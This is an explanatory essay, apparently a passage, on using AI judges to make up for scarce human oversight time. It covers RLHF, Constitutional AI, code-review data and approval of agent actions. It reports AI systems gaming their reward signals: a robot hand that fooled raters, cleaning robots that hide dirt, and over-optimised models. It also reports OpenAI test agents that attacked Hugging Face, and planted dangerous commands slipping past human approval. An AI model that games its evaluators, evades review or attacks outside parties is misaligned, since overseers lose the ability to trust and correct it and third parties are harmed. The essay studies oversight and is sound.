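# Using AI feedback to supervise AI when human oversight is too slow

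## Human feedback, AI feedback and the limit of human time

AI developers rely on human judgement at two points. During training, people rate samples of a model's output, and training pushes the model towards what they prefer. Once the model is in use, people read its answers, approve its actions or stop it. Both kinds of supervision take human attention, and current models produce text, code and decisions faster than anyone can read them. Oversight bandwidth is the amount of AI output that people can judge carefully in a given time. AI feedback, in the broad sense, means giving part of the judging to other models because people don't have enough bandwidth to do it all.

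Norbert Wiener raised this worry in 1960, long before the technology existed, in his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He granted that people will probably come to understand any machine they build, but warned that a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so, leaving human criticism "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the overseer to a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts.

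Wiener argued that an off switch does not solve this, because people need current information to act on. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch but not know when to press it. Delayed information can also be a problem when nothing moves at electronic speed. Wiener imagined a bottle factory run for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

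Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want. We can therefore keep control either by stepping in while the machine runs or by getting the purpose right beforehand. AI developers try both, but a shortage of human time limits both approaches.

### How training on human ratings works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an attempt to get a system's purpose right beforehand when nobody can write that purpose down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely.

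Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the procedure on Atari games and simulated robots. The system acts, and a program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, out of what it did. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. The researchers then fit a reward model to these choices, which is a second neural network that gives each clip a score. They link scores to choices with a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

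P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of clip A, and the prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by 1, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by 3, about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

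Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) gives the usual penalty for a single comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the model scores A higher than B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Fitting lowers the total penalty across all comparisons. The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores every attempt.

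Christiano and colleagues used a reward model to save human time. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person score all of it directly. With the reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons behind the main robotics results amount to between 35 minutes and an hour of work.

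Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, which went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each prompt in a larger set of 33,000, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Human raters preferred answers from the largest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the largest plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

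The name "human feedback" is slightly misleading, because the reinforcement learning stage trains the model on a machine's prediction of what a rater would have said. People supply only the examples behind that prediction, so a limited number of ratings is already used to score far more outputs. The prediction is least reliable on outputs unlike the ones people rated, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting fresh comparisons during training to stop the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

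AI feedback in the narrow, technical sense changes one step of this procedure. A model, the AI judge, follows written instructions to pick the better of the two answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, these instructions are a list of principles. The later steps can stay the same, which is why the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In a newer variant, the judge scores a single answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that is often also written by a model.

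The objection that RLAIF lets a machine do the judging therefore applies to ordinary RLHF too, though less strongly, because the machine's scores in RLHF are still based on human choices about actual outputs. In pure RLAIF, people influence the scores less directly, through the instructions they write and whatever human judgements shaped the judge.

Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method by now, but thinks it has plainly not replaced human data. Some training recipes send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. His rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. This matters for any plan to make up for scarce human ratings with plentiful AI ones, because random errors tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but a systematic preference, such as a judge's preference for its own style of answer, does not.

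### Too little time, or too little knowledge

A person may fail to judge an output well because she lacks the time, or because she can't tell a right answer from a wrong one even with plenty of time. Discussions of AI oversight often conflate these two problems. The term "scalable oversight" adds to the confusion, because one of its two best-known definitions stresses the lack of time and the other stresses the lack of ability.

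*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focuses on human time as a limit on oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The proper test of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody will do that for every training example. The trainers therefore rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the dirt. The paper describes scalable oversight as the problem of getting safe behaviour "even given limited access to the true objective function". It assumes that the designer knows the right objective, or at least has someone to ask, but that asking takes too much time to do often, so the designer has a "limited oversight budget".

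Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. On that definition, more time does not help much, because the overseer lacks the skill. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher similarly said that RLHF assumes people can more or less evaluate what the model does, and that the new problem starts when the model's ability to produce outputs exceeds people's ability to supervise them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) takes a broader view that includes both time and skill, listing the high cost of frequent human evaluation alongside the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, says in its introduction to the subject that the field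 has no clear consensus on what "scalable oversight" includes.

Bowman and colleagues also ran an experiment that happens to separate the two shortages. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and most people lack the specialised knowledge to answer them. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Any fluent, educated reader can answer its questions after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, but the researchers allowed five minutes in all. Participants first answered questions with an unreliable chatbot to consult, then answered different questions alone.

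| Share of correct answers | MMLU (knowledge short) | QuALITY in five minutes (time short) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66% | 50% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the chatbot, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts (MMLU) and untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90% | 94% |

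Help from a model improved results under both shortages. Pooling four unaided people (second row) added nine points on the exam questions, presumably because different people know different things, but only about one point on the stories, where none of the four had read the text. If a reviewer has five minutes for half an hour's reading, adding three more reviewers with five minutes each doesn't help much, because someone still needs the full half hour.

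The samples are small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers also excluded one participant from each group who did very well unaided, because the experiment needs people who lack something the model has. The person excluded from the story task had scored 89% alone and seemed to them an unusually gifted speed reader, which supports the view that the others lacked time.

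A fast AI judge can relieve a shortage of time, but if no one involved, including the judge, has the knowledge to rate the work correctly, it will produce wrong ratings quickly. For that case, researchers have proposed procedures such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. In practice, raters often lack both time and knowledge, and being rushed can hide the fact that they don't understand what they are rating. BlueDot describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but instead learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the people watching. It is hard to say whether those raters needed more time or a better understanding of what they were looking at.

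### Reviewing an agent at work

The feedback discussed so far is used in training, where a late or mistaken rating does limited harm because it is one of tens of thousands, the rated output was only a sample, and developers can train again. Delays and mistakes do more harm in Wiener's other way of keeping control, which is to step in while the machine runs. This now mostly applies to agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages.

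*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several ways for a person to step in: reviewing a plan before the agent executes it, changing an action the agent has proposed, flagging irreversible actions for attention, and redirecting the agent in the middle of a task. The underlying rule is that the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person what it is about to do, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's *Bedrock Agents* has two levels of this. In one, the user only confirms the action, and in the other, control returns to the user, who can change the details first.

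Supervising an agent is much harder for a person than picking the better of two answers. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the user has to pursue her own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices for accuracy and safety, and anticipating their possible consequences. The details she needs are long and dense, appear quickly, and are in components that may change or vanish before she gets to them.

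A long plan is also harder to correct than a single answer because early errors affect later steps, which can look sensible on their own. Suppose an agent mistakes a test database for the live one at its third step. Each of the next forty steps may look sensible, so a reviewer who checks only the forty-third will find nothing wrong. To find the error, she must go back through the whole history. Participants in the chatbot experiment learned something similar on a small scale. They came to trust the model's facts but distrust its long chains of reasoning. They could press a button to clear the conversation from the model's context, and on the exam questions they did so an average of twice per question.

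Human oversight can also be too slow because an agent's actions can't always be undone. Nobody can unsend an email or restore a file that had no backup. Amodei and colleagues discussed this problem for machines that learn by exploring. They observed that a quadcopter can try almost anything high above the ground, where a person has time to rescue it, but not near the ground. They considered having a person check each risky action, but noted that an agent might take too many for this to be practical, or take them too fast for anyone to judge.

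If a company ran 1,000 agents that each took 20 actions an hour, and a person needed 30 seconds to review one action, every hour of operation would produce 20,000 actions and require 600,000 seconds of reviewing. About 167 people would have to be reviewing at any moment, and covering the whole week with 40-hour shifts would take 700 reviewers. These figures hold only if the reviewers keep paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for the state in which agents act faster than their overseers can keep up. The causes it describes include automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and fatigue from repeated requests for approval. Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, have each named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation.

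The company could instead review a random 2% of actions, or 400 an hour, which would take between three and four reviewers. This works fairly well for a recurring fault, because after 35 repetitions the odds are slightly better than even that a reviewer has seen at least one. But any single bad action has a 2% chance of being seen, and if it can't be reversed, catching a later repetition won't undo the harm.

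The obvious improvement is to focus reviewers on the most dangerous actions. In the same consultation, Microsoft proposed sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person. But someone then has to sort through 20,000 actions an hour to find those, and people can't do that by hand any more than they can review them all. Amodei and colleagues had already said that a key challenge is making the agent itself a good judge of which actions are risky. If a model does the sorting, people still make the final decision on every action they see, but the model decides which actions they see.

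## How far human review has fallen behind

The company with 1,000 agents was hypothetical, but researchers have measured the same shortage in real organisations. Most of their data come from software development, because code review leaves records. Developers propose a change to a program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. The hosting service logs who reviewed the change, what they wrote and how long it took.

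### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It did not reach the target until the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

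To estimate how much of this rise came from the tools, the researchers used a method called staggered difference-in-differences. It compares each developer's output before and after her first month with an AI tool, then adjusts for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Simply comparing users with non-users would not have worked, because early adopters were already far more productive before they adopted the tools. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. Her output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of about 1.36. The method is called "staggered" because developers started in different months, which helps to separate the effect of the tools from events that affect everyone at once, such as the announcement of the target.

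The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. But if a developer changes her working habits in the same month that she takes up AI, the estimated effect of AI will include the effect of her new habits. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI use had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. Two stricter versions of the method gave smaller average effects that were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

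This careful design supports only the findings on output. The findings on review come from a single series of monthly figures for the whole company, with no comparison group, so He and colleagues present the review trends as descriptive. They are good evidence of what happened at this company, but the evidence linking them to AI is mainly their timing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
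|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

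People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, even though the percentages fell. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, 89 had a human review and 11 had none. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, of which about 211 had a human review and 99 had none. The number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review grew ninefold.

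Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall turnaround recovered because fewer changes went through careful review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

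Reviewers did not give AI-written changes lighter review. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely to get a human review as those without it, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

### Two readings of the flat revert rate

The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly at this company even as the share of commented reviews nearly halved. If commented reviews keep bad changes out, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of merging such a change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same place, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They seem to have been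 busier in general, with no special need for repairs.

The lost review may have added little. Before the surge, reviewers already approved half of all pull requests without comment, and some of those approvals may have been a formality. Reviewers may have saved their comments for the riskiest changes, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. People who want to end human code review altogether can cite this result.

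The other reading is that the harm does not show up in reverts. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Patches appear in the records as bug fixes, and by April 2026 bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. Part of the growth may also come from AI tools giving fixes clearer titles, since the researchers sorted pull requests largely by title. Code that works but is hard to maintain, or that nobody on the team understands, does not lead to a revert either. Reverts per developer also grew 1.4-fold, even though the share of reverts was stable.

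*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites 2014 work by McIntosh and colleagues, which found that participation in code review predicts how many defects turn up after release. This is evidence that review matters, but it predates AI reviewers, so it can't show whether they are an adequate substitute for human ones.

The company's data can't settle which reading is right, but they are evidence against the fear that quality collapses as soon as people stop commenting on most changes. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, though they can't rule out more defects, more incidents or worse maintainability. Any serious damage from the lost review at this company would have to be slow or hidden, which is plausible because the check for follow-up repairs covered only 7 and 14 days.

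### Open-source AI projects

A single company with an explicit target and unlimited AI tools is an unusual case. Bodkin and colleagues studied the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They propose audits of whether developers understand what they build.

AI-written changes were identified by traces that some tools leave, such as a line in the commit message, an agent's account name or a typical branch name. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests carried such a trace. Many tools leave none, so the true share is higher and the group without detected AI use also contains AI-written code.

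| | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 772 | 603 |
| Share with a human review, all pull requests pooled | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| Share with a human review, projects weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |

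Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with detected AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers pay less attention. The decline looks less dramatic in the second and third rows, which are calculated from Bodkin and colleagues' totals. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, while the rate per line fell much further because the average change became far longer.

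The number of comments per line is the right measure if the extra lines contain as many possible mistakes per line as the old ones, because reviewers are then spreading their attention over more risk. It exaggerates the problem if much of the growth is generated files or repetitive code, and the line count does include generated files and code copied in from elsewhere. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, because a reviewer may read closely and find nothing to say.

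The share of changes that people review is more reassuring. When Bodkin and colleagues pooled all pull requests, changes with detected AI use had a lower review rate in most months, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But pooling gives a project with thousands of pull requests far more weight than one with a few dozen. When they weighted each project by its number of regular contributors instead, the gap disappeared, so in a typical contributor's project, people review AI-written changes as often as any others. This suggests that the unreviewed AI changes are concentrated in a few projects that produce a great many changes per contributor.

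Human review is least common for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts fleet operators and classified them by volume alone, not by signs of AI use. The fleet operators' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, however, the June figure was 44%. Much of the drop therefore comes from newer or less active projects that may never have had much review.

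The share of changes that people reviewed fell sharply at the company but held up in most of the open-source projects. This may be partly because a company can choose to let changes bypass its reviewers, as this one did. Written comments declined in both places, though the measures differ. A smaller share of changes at the company received a human comment, and comments per line fell in the open-source projects, even for changes with no sign of AI use.

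*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Most accepted AI-written pull requests in principle but wanted a limited scope, a stated reason for the change, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When those are missing, the reviewer has to do work that the author used to do. The paper also cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase at their company, so the extra effort per change may depend on the setting.

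### Approving and interrupting agents

People who supervise agents leave fewer public records, and most of the figures come from companies that sell agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97%. It also reports that automated checks have replaced manual approval as the default on most subscription plans.

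A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine. Measuring attention requires giving people requests they should refuse.

Anthropic ran such a test, according to a second-hand account on the software site Hyrax. Testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, so most of them contained enough information to reveal the danger. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it also reported that business customers who used the automatic mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. The testers may also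 have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Even so, approval prompts would look like a strong safeguard only if these problems had greatly lowered the 13.6% figure.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people read plans but approve individual requests without reading them closely.

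*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier, reports that users increasingly let Claude Code run without manual approval as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Part of the shift away from manual approval may just be people changing a default setting they never liked. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still follow the work to some extent, but it doesn't show how often they failed to interrupt when they should have.

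Interviews suggest many developers watch very little while an agent works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning as it ran. They focused on instructions and plans beforehand and on reviewing the result afterwards. The researchers suspect this worked because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents now run for much longer, so the same habit leaves more work unwatched.

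These developers reviewed the agent's code more or less closely depending on what it was for. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many relied on shortcuts, such as taking passed tests as a guarantee of correct code or assuming that the agent had done what its plan described. After each correction, the developer had to review the whole result again, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others.

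Even people who check can miss errors in plain view. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm a web-browsing agent and had them run three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong result. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to an order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

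The same team then designed a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These results are tentative because each study had only 12 people, but they suggest that saving reviewers' time and improving their judgement are separate problems.

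### Inside the AI companies

AI companies use their own agents more heavily than most of their customers do. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the work.

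Figures on how many agents one person supervises are harder to find. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at one of its customers describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an AI adoption scale from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At the top step, hundreds to thousands of agents run, the model starts most of them, and people intervene only in exceptional cases. Cherny placed Anthropic one step below the top and moving towards it.

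OpenAI has published how often people had to step in on research tasks of different lengths. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Those interventions are evidence that people were following the tasks. But the rate could fall because the agents have improved or because people have stopped looking. Bodkin and colleagues add that intervention rates don't distinguish a person who understood the code from one who only reacted to a failure.

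From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after it began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read them all. The delay in identifying the source does not establish how closely anyone was watching the agents in the meantime.

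### Reading less is not the same as missing more

The records from software projects show how much people reviewed and commented on, but not how many faults they missed. Researchers can count missed faults only if they know how many there were to find, either because they planted the faults, as in the test with dangerous commands, or because they checked every result against the right answer, as in the browser study. People missed a great deal in both studies. But neither study has an equivalent from before agents, so they can't show that people now miss more than they used to. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company before the surge suggest that human reviewers were never thorough.

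Bodkin and colleagues discuss two ways to close this gap, both proposed by Chan and colleagues. A company could trace each serious defect back to the review that missed it, and record who or what had checked the change and how long the defect took to surface. It could also have an AI system try to sabotage research and see whether the usual oversight catches it. The first method counts real misses but produces results late, while the second is faster but covers only the kinds of sabotage someone thought to try.

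It is also unclear how far this applies outside software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that programs can check software automatically and that its errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. The flat revert rate may therefore be partly due to automated tests, which most other fields lack. A lawyer who skims a long AI-written contract has no such tests, and a mistake may not surface until there is a dispute.

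## The case for letting AI judges replace most human ratings

Developers can fall back on automated tests when nobody has time to read a software change closely. Supporters of AI judges want a similar check for everything else that models produce. People would write the principles and settle the hard cases, and models would apply the principles to the rest. A model can cheaply judge every output instead of a sample, and it doesn't tire, unlike the testers who let more dangerous commands through as their sessions went on.

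In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into a training method. They pointed out that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to work out their combined effect. People can, however, read and argue about a short list of principles. They wanted to concentrate human effort on "a small amount of legible, focused, high-quality oversight", and described their ultimate goal as making human supervision more efficient, not removing it.

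They also attached two conditions. The supervising model has to become more capable as the supervised model does, and it has to stay aligned with what people want. Much of the later dispute is about whether those conditions hold.

### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests. They wanted to make it harmless without using human labels of harmful answers. In the critique phase, the model rewrites its own answers. In the comparison phase, an AI judge picks the better of two answers.

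One of their prompts asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In the critique phase, the helpful model first recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hack and mentions the legal trouble it could bring. Finally, the researchers pair the new answer with the original question, as if it had been the model's first response, and use the result as a training example.

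The researchers wrote 16 principles, each a pair of instructions, one to criticise an answer and one to revise it. They ran four rounds of criticism and revision per prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round. The 182,831 prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers; people wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh language model on the revisions from all the rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

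In the comparison phase, this newly trained model produces two answers to the wifi question. Suppose answer A only refuses, while answer B explains the problem and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. The researchers give the judge, a separate model, the conversation, both answers and a principle for choosing the less harmful one. They format this as a multiple-choice question that ends with "The answer is:", so the judge should write A or B next.

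A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The researchers take the probabilities of the letters A and B and rescale them to add up to 1. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.6, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words, the label for B is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. This is called a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that B won.

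The researchers then fit a reward model, which they call a preference model, to these labels. With a soft label p for answer B, the usual penalty for a comparison becomes a weighted average of the penalties for the two possible choices:

penalty = −p · log σ(r(B) − r(A)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(A) − r(B))

For p = 0.75, the penalty is lowest when B's score is 1.10 higher than A's, because σ(1.10) is about 0.75. If the gap grows to 3, the penalty rises from 0.56 to 0.80. With a hard label, the penalty would keep falling as the gap grew, so this comparison would always push the preference model towards more certainty. Soft labels make the scores reflect the judge's uncertainty. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly accurate.

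The researchers also asked the judge to reason step by step before choosing, which made large judges more accurate. But the judge then almost always gave its choice a probability near 100%. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities, which served as training labels, to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, even a completely certain choice corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.41 between the two answers. Without it, the trained models learned to give more extreme answers.

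The reinforcement learning is then the same as in RLHF. If the preference model scores explanations higher than bare refusals, the final model will answer the wifi question more like B.

### Results, and the human labels that remained

Crowdworkers made about 18,400 comparisons between 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. They were also almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier model had often answered sensitive questions with a canned refusal.

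The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human labels behind the rival model were collected earlier, when workers were simply asked to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasiveness. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than the switch to an AI judge. Supporters can still count this in the method's favour, since updating the human labels would have meant collecting them again, while updating an AI judge only takes a new sentence in its instructions.

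Training on AI feedback also led to over-optimisation. Models trained for too long became harsh, or ended their answers to most provocative prompts with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model had learned to reward a caring tone, and the training led the models to overuse it.

The method also used more human feedback than its reputation suggests. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues had also used human ratings to train the helpful model that wrote the first answers. They expected that developers could do without human labels for helpfulness too, but left that to future work.

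### Rubrics and specifications

In a post on the principles behind its assistant Claude, Anthropic explained that human feedback had previously set the model's values implicitly, and that written principles make those values easier to understand and adjust. Developers can apply the same idea with much more detailed instructions than "choose the less harmful answer".

A rubric suits tasks with several separate requirements. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a lease. The rubric might give five points for stating the rent and notice period correctly, three for mentioning who pays for repairs, and two for plain language. An AI judge checks each item. A summary that leaves out the repairs but gets the rest right earns 7 of 10 points, and 0.7 can be used directly as the reward, without comparing a second answer or fitting a preference model. People can see which item lost points, and the judge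 has less to interpret when asked "does the summary say who pays for repairs?" than when asked "which summary is better?".

The weakness of a rubric is that only listed items count. If a lease contains an unusual penalty clause that the rubric doesn't list, a summary can omit the clause without losing points. A model trained on many such rubrics may learn to cover what rubrics usually include instead of what the reader needs. Having another model write the rubric saves more human time, but then people no longer choose the criteria for each task either.

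A specification is a document that describes how a model should behave across many situations, so it is broader than a rubric. People don't have to write new criteria for every task, but the judge has more to interpret, including which passages apply to the answer it is rating.

Automated graders can also assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is expanding its use of such graders. They reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A grader that checks only the final result would give no credit for these behaviours.

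### The judge interprets the principles

One of the principles in *Constitutional AI* tells the judge to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. People can disagree about what wisdom or politeness requires, and the judge has to decide in each case, so a critic can object that the important decisions have moved from people to a model. Bai and colleagues describe the preference model as a distillation of a language model's interpretations of the principles. If the judge interprets politeness as never contradicting the user, it will apply that interpretation to every comparison.

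Human raters also interpret their instructions. Anthropic asked its earlier crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, and refusing to engage often looked like the safest choice, although nobody had told them that evasive answers were good. That interpretation was implicit in a large set of labels, so no one could fix it by editing a sentence. With an AI judge, developers can change the wording of the instructions, rerun the same comparisons and see which verdicts change. Bai and colleagues rewrote principles when their models became preachy, and the behaviour seemed to improve. They also drew at random from 16 principles, which kept any single wording from deciding every verdict.

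This is a good answer to people who prefer human ratings because they seem to keep people in charge, but it does not show that people will notice when a judge has misread a principle. Developers can send cases with a soft label near 0.5 to a person, but a judge that has confidently misread a principle will produce labels near 0 or 1, so those cases won't be sent to anyone.

Reading the judge's written reasons helps only if they explain its verdicts. In the critique phase, the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were usually better. Large models improved their answers almost as much without writing criticisms first, so the reason a model gives for a change is not always what produced it.

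### Ending mandatory human code review

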